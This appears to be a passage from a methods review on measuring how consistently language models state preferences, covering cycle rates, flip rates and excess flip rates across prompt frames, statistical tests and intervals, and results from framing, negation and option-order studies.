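| Yu and colleagues | An item in a loop, including ties | 68% for one judge | Near 100% in large sets |

Definitions therefore account for the most striking differences. The number of answers per pair also matters, because taking the majority of several answers removes most of the cycles that random error causes. The number of answers alone could make Wang and colleagues' rates higher than Mazeika and colleagues' rates, even for the same model and items.

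The choice of items also has a large effect. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate doubled when the answers it judged were closer in quality. Items that differ in many ways may also produce more cycles than portfolios, which can be ranked with a single formula. When Wasson and colleagues compared seven moral principles, 24 of their 60 sets of choices violated weak transitivity, and sampling error did not cause these violations. But this figure isn't comparable with a cycle rate, because each set contains 35 triads and a single cyclic triad is enough to make the whole set violate weak transitivity.

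More capable models probably do produce fewer cycles. The trend appears in both stated preferences and tasks that models carry out, and GPT-4-Turbo did much better than GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge. But the more capable models in these studies also tended to be more decisive or less biased by position, and either difference would reduce cycles even if the underlying rankings were no more consistent. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare models on triads where their win probabilities are equally far from one half, averaging over both orders and collecting enough answers to keep sampling error small.

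## Computing a flip rate across prompt frames

A flip rate measures how often a model's choice changes with the frame. Before computing one, a researcher has to decide which changes to the prompt should not affect the choice.

### Which frames ask the same question

The table orders common changes by how clearly they preserve the question.

| Change | Example | Reason the winner might properly change |
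|---|---|---|
| Option order and labels | The contract comes first instead of the program, or "Red" and "Blue" replace "A" and "B" | None |
| Paraphrase | "Which option do you prefer?" becomes "Which of these choices would you select?" | The new words may mean something slightly different |
| Logically equivalent rewording | "Which task would you rather do?" becomes "Which task would you rather skip?" | The prompt may not guarantee that the other task goes ahead |
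| Gain against loss | "80% chance of success" becomes "20% chance of not succeeding" | A speaker's choice of words can hint at what they expect |
| Role or purpose | "You are Joe Biden" comes before the question | The question is now about someone else's preferences |

When the order or labels change, the researcher has to compare the options chosen, not the letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) points out that a model that answers A in every order picks a different option each time.

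Mazeika and colleagues tested the label and paraphrase changes in the table. They also added typing errors, translated the questions into six other languages, and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. Of these changes, translation needs the most checking. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used a model to translate 419 comparisons between two answers into Chinese and told it to keep every mistake, since correcting the weaker answer could change which one deserved to win. An automatic check flagged 19 comparisons for problems such as severe shortening or changed numbers, but it could not detect translations that had repaired an argument.

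For logically equivalent rewordings, Liu and colleagues measure negation invariance, the share of pairs where the model's judgement reverses when the question does. Subtracting this share from 1 gives a flip rate. But inverting the question also inverts the effect of position bias. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the program always comes first. The model picks the program both when asked which task it would rather do and when asked which it would rather skip, so the contract wins under the second wording. Every pair flips, whereas a paraphrase with the options in the same order would produce no flips. Asking in both orders equally often avoids this, because each task's win probability is then one half under both wordings.

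The gain and loss example comes from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment, and stated the chance of a good outcome at four levels. Two people checked that the gain and loss versions described the same decision and that neither added any hints.

Some frames are harder to classify. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote "a post with harmful ideology" as "a contested idea raising an open debate", and treated the facts as unchanged. The second version omits that the post is harmful, so a model could have a good reason to change its answer. They also gave the more immediate or vivid wording to whichever option the model had originally rejected. Their flip rate therefore measures how often wording chosen to push a model off its first choice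 succeeds, and it is probably higher than the rate for arbitrary rewording.

Giving a model a role can change the question it is answering. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as different politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The model was following the prompt, so the low correlation isn't a sign of instability.

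Telling a judge what a prompt is for can be harmless for some items and misleading for others. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge two models' answers to 500 prompts, with and without a sentence saying that the prompt came from a coding-assistance task. In fact, 253 did, but the other 247 were mathematics problems. Adding the sentence changed verdicts detectably more often than rerunning the judge on an unchanged prompt, but only for the mathematics problems. Averaging flips from this kind of frame with flips from swapped labels would give a rate with no clear meaning, so each type of frame needs its own flip rate.

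### Sample flips and repeat disagreement

The sample flip rate is how often one answer drawn under each of two frames names different winners. Suppose the program beats the contract with probability p in the first frame and q in the second. The answers differ if the program wins only in the first frame, which has probability p(1 − q), or only in the second, which has probability q(1 − p). The sum is:

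sample flip rate = p + q − 2pq

If an option's win probability is p under one frame and q under the other, two sampled answers, one from each frame, differ with probability p + q − 2pq. If p and q are both 0.8, this is 1.6 − 1.28, or 0.32, so the answers differ 32 percent of the time even though the frame has no effect. Two answers to the identical prompt would differ just as often. A sample flip rate can't be interpreted without this repeat disagreement, which equals 2p(1 − p) for a win probability of p.

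Taking the majority answer in each frame lowers the floor. When the program's win probability is 0.8, a majority of five answers picks it about 94 percent of the time, so two such majorities differ about 11 percent of the time. With eleven answers, they differ about 2 percent of the time. But majorities hardly help when the choice is close. If the win probability is 0.55 in both frames, single answers differ 49.5 percent of the time, and majorities of five still differ 48 percent of the time.

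Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't necessarily remove the floor either, because hosted models can still give different answers to identical requests. Yorke ran one judging setup three times on the same day at temperature 0, with a fixed version of GPT-4.1. The outcome (a win for one answer, a win for the other, or a tie) changed between two runs on an average of 21.2 percent of prompts. The answers came from two models that Yorke chose for their similar quality, so the floor would probably be lower for answers that differed more.

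Some researchers use "flip rate" to describe how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines it as the share of repeated answers that don't match the majority. If an option wins with probability 0.8, that share is 20 percent, but two repeats differ 32 percent of the time. Yagubyan found an average flip rate of 13.6 percent for two models acting as judges, and concluded that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun. That estimate is probably too low because, ignoring ties, an average of 13.6 percent implies that two runs would differ between 14 and 24 percent of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across questions.

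### The excess flip rate

The excess flip rate is the sample flip rate minus the average repeat disagreement within the two frames. The average of 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q) is p − p² + q − q². Subtracting this from the sample flip rate gives:

(p + q − 2pq) − (p − p² + q − q²) = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

The excess is therefore the squared difference between the two win probabilities. It is zero when the frame does not affect the win probability, and positive otherwise.

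Yorke uses the same calculation. One alternative setup asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. Its outcome differed from the default setup's on 41.6 percent of prompts. The repeat disagreement was 21.2 percent for the default and 5.6 percent for the alternative. Subtracting the average of these two rates, 13.4 percent, leaves an excess of 28.2 percentage points.

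Subtracting only the default setup's repeat disagreement would have given about 20 points. In other cases, this shortcut can hide an effect. If the win probability is 0.6 in the default frame and 0.9 in the other, the sample flip rate is 0.42 and the default's repeat disagreement is 0.48. The difference is −0.06, so answers look more stable across frames than across reruns of the default. Subtracting the two frames' average repeat disagreement, 0.33, gives the correct excess of 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 gap in win probability.

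The excess is the square of the shift in win probability, so it can look small even when the shift isn't. An excess of 1 percentage point on a single pair means the win probability moved by 10 points, and an excess of 4 points means it moved by 20. Averaged over many pairs, the excess is the mean squared shift, and its square root is a typical shift in win probability. A researcher who reports an average excess of 4 points could add that the typical shift is 20 points, although this might come from moderate shifts in every pair or large shifts in a few.

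The squared-difference result assumes that answers are independent. If a provider stores an answer and returns it when the same prompt is repeated, repeat disagreement will be zero and the excess will be too high. Yorke notes that repeats from a single day may also miss variation between days. Running the frames in a mixed order, instead of finishing one before starting the next, would keep a change in the provider's software from being mistaken for an effect of the frame.

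### A shift without a reversal

The winner reversal rate is the share of pairs whose majority winner differs between two frames. A pair's winner reverses if p and q are on opposite sides of one half. A reversal is different from a large excess, as these examples show.

| Win probability in frame 1 | Win probability in frame 2 | Sample flip rate | Average repeat disagreement | Excess flip rate | Winner reverses |
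|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 | no |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.455 | 0.295 | 0.16 | no |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.64 | yes |

The shift in the second row is large but doesn't change the winner, and the shift in the third row is small but reverses it. A user who gets one answer would notice the larger shift more, but a researcher who keeps only the arrows of a preference graph would miss it and see only the reversal in the third row.

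Hwang and colleagues separate these cases by adding up the absolute changes in the two options' probabilities, which gives twice the difference between p and q. They call a total of 0.3 or more a high shift. The second row is a high shift without a flip, and the third is a flip with a low shift. When they only paraphrased scenarios for Llama 3.1 8B, more than three quarters of the flips came with a low shift. Many of these flips probably came from near-ties that sampling error alone could have reversed.

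The excess, the winner reversal rate and the preference margin (the distance of the win probability from one half) are all worth reporting. Yorke's results show why the margin matters. Yorke averaged verdicts on a five-point scale over the two presentation orders, which gave margins from 0 to 2. When Yorke reran the default setup, 43.4 percent of outcomes changed at a margin of 0, but only about 5 percent did at the two highest margins. The excess from changing the instructions was largest for moderate preferences, which the raw flip rates wouldn't have shown. Averaged over the seven alternative setups, it was 18.8 points at a margin of 0, 23.4 points at a margin of 1, and 10.3 points at the highest margin.

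Yorke took the margins from a third run, separate from the two used to count changes. If the margins had come from the first of those two runs, a pair with a clear preference that happened to tie in that run would count as a near-tie, and also as a change when the next run returned to the usual winner. This would make the link between small margins and flips look stronger than it is.

### Estimating the rates from a few answers

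Researchers have to estimate p and q, and the squared difference between their estimates is too high on average. If both win probabilities are 0.8 and each estimate comes from ten answers, the squared difference averages 0.032, even though the true excess is zero. Taking the square root of that average would give an apparent shift of about 18 points.

The solution is to count pairs of answers. Suppose the program wins 8 answers out of 10 in one frame and 6 out of 10 in the other. Of the 100 ways to pair an answer from each frame, (8 × 4) + (2 × 6) = 44 disagree, so the sample flip rate is 0.44. Within the first frame, 16 of the 45 possible pairs disagree (0.356), and within the second, 24 of the 45 do (0.533). Subtracting the average repeat disagreement, 0.444, from the flip rate gives an estimated excess slightly below zero. The difference between 8 and 6 wins is about what sampling error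 would produce.

An estimate for one pair can be negative, and a researcher should keep negative values when averaging over pairs, because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back. Zhang and colleagues collected three answers per frame and compared all nine combinations across frames, which makes better use of the data than only matching first with first, second with second, and third with third.

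The winner reversal rate also needs a floor. One option is to collect two separate sets of answers in each frame and count how often their majorities disagree. Subtracting the average of the two frames' disagreement rates from the winner reversal rate gives an excess for majorities. This excess follows the same squared-difference formula, with p and q now standing for the probability that a majority picks the program. As the number of answers grows, each of these probabilities approaches 0 or 1, so the excess approaches 1 if the winner truly reverses and 0 if it doesn't. The convergence can be slow. For win probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the excess is 0.03 with majorities of five answers and only about 0.47 with majorities of 101.

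Yagubyan estimates that 11 answers are enough, on average, for a majority to match the majority of 50 answers 95 percent of the time. The smaller sets were drawn from the same 50 answers, so agreement had to reach 100 percent when all 50 were used, even for a tied pair. The majority of a new set of answers would match less often. A researcher could collect ten answers for each pair and then collect most of the remaining answers for the close pairs, as long as the final count excludes the first ten.

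### More than two frames

With several frames, a researcher can compute the flip rate for every pair of frames and take the average, or count the items or pairs whose winner changed at least once. The second figure depends heavily on the number of frames. Suppose the program beats the contract with probability 0.8 in every frame, and the researcher takes one answer from each. The chance that the answers are not all the same is 32 percent with two frames, 59 percent with four and 83 percent with eight. The average over pairs of frames stays at 32 percent.

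Yorke's data show the same growth. Over 17 runs, with two or three repeats of each of eight setups, 73.6 percent of prompts changed outcome at least once, while no single alternative setup differed from the default on more than 46.6 percent.

The number of frames can also affect the flip rate, even without sampling error. Ok and colleagues read the most probable answer directly from the model, so their results have no sampling error. They count a flip if the answer changes across any of the option orders they tried. Adding orders can therefore raise the rate but never lower it, and a rate based on only two of their orders can't be higher than theirs. "Changed at least once" is still a sensible measure for finding choices that stay the same in every frame, but comparing two models on it requires the same frames and the same number of answers.

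*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) averages over pairs of orders. It counts a flip if either the best or the worst response in a ranked list changes, so its flip rate is higher than if it tracked only the best response. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses a similar measure, Gini impurity, for a model that classifies each text under 64 prompts. Gini impurity is the chance that two prompts drawn at random, with repeats allowed, give different labels. It is 0 if all the prompts give the same label and 0.5 if they split evenly between two labels. With 64 prompts, it is almost the same as the share of prompt pairs that disagree.

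Unlike these measures, the excess flip rate subtracts repeat disagreement. Its average over all pairs of frames equals twice the sample variance of the win probability across frames. For win probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, three of the six pairs have an excess of 0.16 and the others have none, so the average is 0.08. This average doesn't show that a single frame caused the whole effect, so it helps to report the largest excess as well.

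### Ties and refusals

If the model may also answer "tie" or refuse, repeat disagreement is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the outcomes. Ellerman (2013), in *Information as Distinctions*, describes this quantity as the chance that two independent draws differ. *What can (partition) logic contribute to information theory?* (2016) shows that the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between the outcome probabilities in the two frames. With two outcomes, this is again (p − q)².

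A large excess can then come from a change in how often the model chooses at all. Suppose a model picks the program 80 percent of the time and the contract 20 percent in one frame. In another, it picks the program 50 percent of the time, picks the contract 10 percent, and refuses the other 40 percent. The excess is 0.13. If we exclude the refusals to measure only preference, the program's win probability is 0.8 in the first frame and 0.83 in the second, and the excess is only 0.001. Both figures are correct, but the 0.13 mainly reflects the change in refusals.

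Zhang and colleagues let models answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and report both the rate of any change of answer and the rate of direct reversals between "yes" and "no". Switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4 percent of cases, but directly reversed it in only 0.6 percent. Reporting only the first figure would give a very different impression from reporting only the second.

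Repeat disagreement also depends on the rule for combining presentation orders. If a judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers an answer in the other, Yorke counts a win for that answer. Counting such cases as ties lowers the default setup's repeat disagreement from 21.2 to 19.3 percent.

If refusal counted as an outcome, a model that refuses every time would have no repeat disagreement and might look perfectly stable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) avoids this by marking the variation between repeats as undefined when there are fewer than two valid answers. A researcher who drops such pairs should compute every term in the excess from the same remaining pairs. It also helps to separate refusals from technical failures. In one of Yorke's earlier runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to give a readable verdict 18 times, but eight of those replies had reached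 the length limit.

### Testing whether a frame has an effect

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare yes-or-no results from the same cases under two conditions. It uses only the cases where the results differ, and tests whether changes in one direction are more common than changes in the other. It is often the wrong test for winners of pairs, because frequent changes can go undetected if they are balanced between the two directions. Suppose the winner changes in 40 pairs out of 100, with 20 changes towards the item the researcher listed first and 20 towards the item listed second. The flip rate is 40 percent, but the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 1, as it does whenever the two counts are equal (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*).

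The test is useful when the direction of the flips matters, such as when checking whether a loss frame makes a model choose the safer option more often. Yin used it to check whether translation changed how often judges picked the correct answer. It did for every judge, and all were most accurate in English. However, Yin counted the two presentation orders of each comparison as separate cases. Verdicts on the same two answers are unlikely to be independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

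Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version of the test because the exact test is too cautious. The exact test's false alarm rate is allowed to reach 5 percent, but it was barely above 3 percent even with 100 cases. The mid-p value is the exact two-sided p-value minus the probability of the observed split. If seven changes go one way and one goes the other, the exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. The mid-p test's false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent in all 9,595 situations they examined.

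To test for changes in any direction, a researcher can shuffle the answers. With ten answers per frame, the researcher pools the 20 answers for each pair of items, divides them at random into two groups of ten, and calculates the average excess over all pairs. Repeating the shuffle several thousand times shows how large the excess would be if the frame had no effect. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give an excess as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shuffles have to keep the presentation orders balanced, or position bias could affect the comparison.

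### Intervals when pairs share items

The shuffle test applies only to the pairs in the study. Estimating the flip rate for other items of the same kind requires a confidence interval, and the usual formula makes the interval too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, but each item appears in 49 of them, and one badly worded item could cause flips in most of its pairs. The study therefore contains much less information than 1,225 independent cases would.

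*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives the variance of an average over pairs. Suppose each item adds its own effect, with variance G, to every pair it belongs to, and each pair has some leftover variation, with variance R. For n items, the variance of the average is:

4G/n + R/C(n,2)

The second term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but the first shrinks only as the number of items grows. Suppose the flip rate is 20 percent over all 1,225 pairs, and item effects cause a tenth of the variance between pairs. The usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of about ±2.2 percentage points, but the correct interval is about ±5.4 points.

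The problem gets worse with more items, because the usual formula's interval shrinks too quickly. In a simulation in *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023), pairs that shared a member had a correlation of one third. The 95 percent intervals contained the true value 42 percent of the time with 50 members and 29 percent of the time with 200.

The remedy is to resample whole items, a method called the node or vertex bootstrap. A computer draws 50 items at random with replacement from the original 50, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every pair among the drawn items, repeats the pairs of any item drawn more than once, and recalculates the flip rate. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. An item drawn twice would also be paired with itself. The first of these papers leaves such pairs out, while a version in *Confidence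 Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) replaces them with random pairs from the original data. In the simulation with 50 to 200 members, resampling members raised coverage to between 90 and 94 percent.

Each of Yorke's prompts had its own two answers, so comparisons shared no items. Resampling whole prompts, with all of a prompt's runs kept together, was therefore enough. Zhang and colleagues did the same with scenarios, keeping all of each scenario's probability levels and models together.

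Either kind of interval still describes only the frames in the study. Eight prompts that a researcher wrote aren't a random sample of what users might type, and resampling the items won't show how the model would respond to a ninth prompt.

### From reversals to rank correlation

Some researchers compare whole rankings instead of counting flips. If the winners in each of two frames form a complete ranking with no ties, the winner reversal rate r determines Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

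tau = 1 − 2r

If 10 percent of pairs reverse, tau is 0.8. If half of them reverse, as happens on average with two unrelated rankings, tau is 0. When the choices contain cycles, r is still meaningful, but it no longer compares two rankings.

Mazeika and colleagues use a different measure, the Pearson correlation between the fitted utilities in two frames. Many pairs can flip even when this correlation is high. If the utilities follow a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation of 0.98 means that about 6 percent of pairs change order between frames, or roughly 8,000 pairs for 500 items. A correlation of 0.99 still means 4.5 percent. The correlation of 0.13 between the simulated Sanders and Trump would mean about 46 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the rankings were unrelated.

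They compare their correlations with those for randomly generated utilities, which shows that the agreement between frames isn't accidental but not how much disagreement the frames caused. A better baseline is the correlation between two sets of utilities from the same frame, because sampling error alone keeps that correlation below 1.

A frame could also leave the fitted utilities mostly unchanged while changing many of the choices that don't fit one score per item. The reversals that a correlation captures are mostly between items close in value. A model whose utilities have a correlation of 0.98 between frames over 500 varied outcomes could therefore still change its top choice often on a short list of similar outcomes.

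## How often a change of frame changes the model's choice

Few researchers have measured both the effect of a frame and how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question again. In the studies that measured both, describing a chance of failure instead of a chance of success clearly changed models' advice, while reordering the options sometimes changed answers no more than repeating the question did.

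### Gains and losses

In one scenario from Zhang and colleagues, a person with $20,000 in savings asks whether to invest $8,000 of it in a friend's startup. The gain version is worded as a 60 percent chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version as a 40 percent chance of not getting one. The model answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

To measure noise, one study rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and gave each version three times to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. Answers to the same prompt differed in 7.12 percent of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions differed in 34.32 percent. The excess flip rate is the difference between these two figures, 27.2 percentage points.

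With three possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared changes in their probabilities. If the frame only moved answers from "uncertain" to "no", a shift of 52 percentage points in every case would produce the observed excess. But repeated answers mostly agreed, so the frame more likely changed the answer completely in about a quarter of cases and hardly at all in the rest.

GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive of the three models, changing its choice in 56.5 percent of comparisons, but the other two also changed more often, on average, than repeat disagreement can explain. They averaged 23 percent, while their repeat disagreement can't have averaged more than about 11 percent, since the average for all three models was 7.12 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed in 14.1 percent of comparisons, and the three-model average doesn't show whether the frame had any effect on that model alone.

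The main run covered all 240 scenarios and seven models, with one answer per prompt. GPT-4o-mini again changed its choice most often, in 63.3 percent of cases. The other six ranged from 21.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33.4 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 was no more stable than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini (29.2 percent).

This run had no repeats, but the direction of the changes is evidence that they were not random. Of 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version, and another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts make up 92 percent of the changes, and both make the advice less favourable when the prompt mentions failure. Random variation would have produced about as many changes in the other direction. Three people also rated a sample of the replies without knowing which version each one answered. They found that replies to the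 loss version presented the decision as slightly riskier (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale).

Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, so the frame mostly affects whether the model gives a definite answer or chooses "uncertain". Removing the "uncertain" option would probably produce more reversals, but these data don't show how many. The change may be partly reasonable if mentioning failure hints that the person is worried.

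Zhang and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first stated both probabilities in every prompt, and the rate of change fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent. They present this as a large improvement in consistency, but stating both probabilities makes the gain and loss versions identical, so the 6.7 percent is just a second measurement of repeat disagreement, close to the first. This remedy is still useful to a developer who can rewrite users' questions before the model reads them. The second remedy kept the two versions different and told the model to work out both probabilities before advising. The rate of change fell only to 22.8 percent, so the models were still sensitive to the frame.

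### Retelling a scenario

Paraphrasing is a stricter baseline than repetition because it shows how often a change of wording alone alters the answer. Hwang and colleagues paraphrased scenarios by translating them into another language and back. They compared these paraphrases with three kinds of frame in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. The first retold the scenario to emphasise a value, such as security. The second stressed the immediate consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other. The third made an option more vivid.

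The table shows how often the majority answer, out of ten, differed from the majority answer under the original wording in three small open-weight models from 2024. The rate for paraphrases is in brackets.

| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on a value | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Immediate or long-term emphasis | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
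| Vivid wording | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Across six model families, including closed ones, changing the frame flipped the model's choice more often than paraphrasing did, by an average of 21.3 percentage points for values and 8.6 points for time. For vividness, the difference was about zero.

A paraphrase can have a real effect of its own, so these differences aren't excess flip rates in the earlier sense, and the comparison is conservative. But the frames also pushed against each model's original answer, which favours a large result. Suppose a model picks an option with probability 0.7 and a frame can move this by 30 points. Pushing against the option lowers the probability to 0.4 and changes the winner, while pushing towards it raises the probability to 1 and leaves the winner the same. Frames pushing in random directions would therefore change the winner half as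 often. Subtracting the paraphrase flip rate doesn't correct for this, because a paraphrase isn't aimed in either direction.

Some of the rewritten scenarios also changed the facts. In one original scenario, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". In the version that emphasised security, the disaster is "certain and absolute". A model that accepts the sacrifice only in the second version may be responding sensibly to a greater danger. This example received the top score in the quality checks, so other changes of this kind probably passed too.

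The emphasis on time raises a similar problem. Its largest effect was in medical triage, where Llama's flip rate was 78.8 percent, compared with 42.2 percent for paraphrases. In an emergency, the immediacy of a consequence is a good reason to choose one option over another. In the moral dilemmas, the same emphasis changed Llama's and Mistral's answers slightly less often than a paraphrase did.

In a typical vivid rewrite, a clerk "snaps" an alert into a judge's hands instead of handing it over. Such rewrites add almost nothing relevant to the decision, and they had no more effect than paraphrases. The size of the effect therefore roughly matches how much each kind of rewrite changes the content. The value frames may still have an effect of their own, but a fair estimate would need rewrites that keep every fact and favor each choice equally often.

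Hwang and colleagues also told the models to evaluate the scenarios objectively. This raised Llama's overall flip rate from 28.6 to 50.7 percent, and the other two models also ended up slightly above 50 percent. Random choices between two options would flip half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers instead of making them more sensitive to frames.

### Two descriptions of one vote

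The largest shift in this group of studies comes from an imaginary vote. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to choose between options A and B when people could die depending on the result. They gave each model two descriptions of the vote, 20 times each, at a temperature of 0.1. The share of replies choosing B rose from 4.3 percent under the first description to 68.8 percent under the second.

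Repeat noise can't explain this. If we count every reply as either B or not B, with refusals as not B, each model's excess flip rate is the square of its shift in probability. The average shift is 64.5 points, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the average excess must be at least 42 points. Excluding refusals widens the contrast to 4.5 percent versus 76.5 percent.

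Wang and Zhang call the two descriptions logically equivalent, but each leaves out something that the other states.

| Outcome | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| A-voters, if most choose A | Survive | Not stated |
| A-voters, if most choose B | Survive | Survive |
| B-voters, if most choose A | Die | Die |
| B-voters, if most choose B | Not stated | Survive |
| An exact tie | A-voters survive; B-voters not stated | Not stated |

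The first description states that choosing A is safe, which a reader has to infer from the second. It also specifies that "every living human" is voting, a detail the second omits. Only the second states that everyone survives if B wins. A reader can fill most of these gaps with the obvious answer, and the two descriptions then match.

Even if the two descriptions described exactly the same outcomes, the vote wouldn't isolate the effect of framing, because the risk of choosing B depends on how other people vote. If everyone reads a description that emphasizes B's benefits, more of them will probably choose B, which makes it safer. A model that prefers everyone to survive could then reasonably choose B under the second description and A under the first, because the wording is evidence of how others will vote.

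The effect was widespread but uneven. Mistral's models never chose B under the first description and always chose it under the second. Claude models also never chose B under the first, and always did under the second when they gave a valid answer, though they refused more than a quarter of the time. Gemini's share of B choices rose from zero to 37.5 percent. DeepSeek's rose only from 25 to 35 percent, which wasn't statistically significant, but Wang and Zhang tested just three DeepSeek models, so this is weak evidence that the family is stable.

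The change in description had less effect on models that reasoned visibly. In replies with visible reasoning, models chose B 0.3 percent of the time under the first description and 25.4 percent under the second. In replies without it, they chose B 5.4 and 81.1 percent of the time. Reasoning may help a model identify A as always safe. But the two groups contain different models, so another difference between the models could be the cause.

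### "Should" and "should not"

Negation looks like a cleaner test, since agreeing that someone should do something seems to conflict with agreeing that they shouldn't. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 ethical scenarios with four proposals each, and asked them to agree or disagree with one proposal at a time. In one scenario, a repairman can't afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he knows a store that would be easy to rob. The proposals are that he should rob it, that he should not rob it, that he should save his daughter even if this means robbing it, and that he should not save her if it means robbing it.

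Elkins and Chun collected 30 answers to each proposal, mostly at temperature 0.7, and calculated the rate at which the model supported the action, counting disagreement with "should not" as support. Their index, which averaged 0.52, is the highest of the four rates minus the lowest, so it measures a shift in probability rather than a flip rate.

Noise alone would make this index positive, because the highest of four estimates is nearly always above the lowest. For a model that supports the action half the time under every wording, 30 answers per wording would give an average index of about 0.19. The observed average is far above that, and the differences between wordings were statistically significant in 61.9 percent of model-scenario combinations. In a separate check, the index didn't fall when Elkins and Chun set the temperature to 0.

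The eight small open-weight models averaged 0.81, and the US and Chinese commercial models both averaged 0.36. The commercial models varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Reasoning variants were more consistent in the two clearest comparisons, with scores falling from 0.48 to 0.23 for Grok 4.1 and from 0.39 to 0.32 for Kimi K2.

Elkins and Chun suggest that models respond to the action and fail to process the "not". Their results look different when we convert them back into the share of answers that disagreed with each proposal.

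| Proposal | Chinese commercial | US commercial | Small open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 69% | 75% | 71% |
| Should not do it | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| Should achieve the goal even if it means doing it | 66% | 66% | 54% |
| Should not achieve the goal if it means doing it | 49% | 61% | 97% |

If the small models ignored the "not", they would disagree with the second proposal about as often as with the first, and with the fourth about as often as with the third. The rates are fairly close for the first pair (80 against 71 percent) but far apart for the second (97 against 54 percent). A general tendency to disagree fits better, since these models disagreed with each of the four proposals more than half the time. This would be a response bias, like always picking the first option, and would be little evidence of how a model values robbery or surgery.

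Some of the answers are also consistent with each other, because someone who thinks the robbery would be permissible but not required can disagree both that the man should do it and that he should not. The fourth proposal is about not saving a child, which many people would reject whatever they think of robbery. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the wordings may suggest different things even if they are logically equivalent. A forced choice between robbing the store and not robbing it, with the order of the options balanced, would avoid both problems.

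The commercial models are much less inconsistent on average in the simple contrast between "should" and "should not". The Chinese models disagreed with "should" 69 percent of the time, so if they were perfectly consistent they would have disagreed with "should not" 31 percent of the time, and they did so 27 percent of the time. The US models would have disagreed with "should not" 25 percent of the time if they were perfectly consistent, but did so 40 percent of the time. These averages could understate the inconsistency, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

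### When asking again changes as much

Ok and colleagues tested the effect of option order on three closed OpenAI models, using four-option MMLU questions. They asked each question with its options in four orders, and used the first order twice. The table shows how often two answers to the same question differed.

| Model | Same order twice | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
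| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer detectably more often when the order changed than when the same order was repeated, and four fifths of its disagreement would have occurred without a change of order. Without the repeats for comparison, the effect of order would have looked much larger, because the answer changed at least once across the four orders on 3.6 percent of questions for Sol, 11.6 percent for Terra and 34.2 percent for Luna.

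For many open-weight models, Ok and colleagues' results contain no repeat noise, so the order effects are real. In eight of these models, about 38 percent of answers, on average, changed at least once across four orders. The changes were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, and more accurate models changed less. This also limits what we can infer about preferences from the three closed models. A model that can answer a factual question correctly is likely to give the same answer in any order, but its choice between two equally preferred tasks may still depend on the order.

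Language models that judge text face many close choices, and their verdicts on the same pair often vary. Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, with the answers in each pair deliberately close in quality. For each model, eight pairs had more than 20 percent of verdicts that differed from the most common one, while eight or ten pairs, depending on the model, had none. The average of 13.6 percent therefore describes few of the pairs well.

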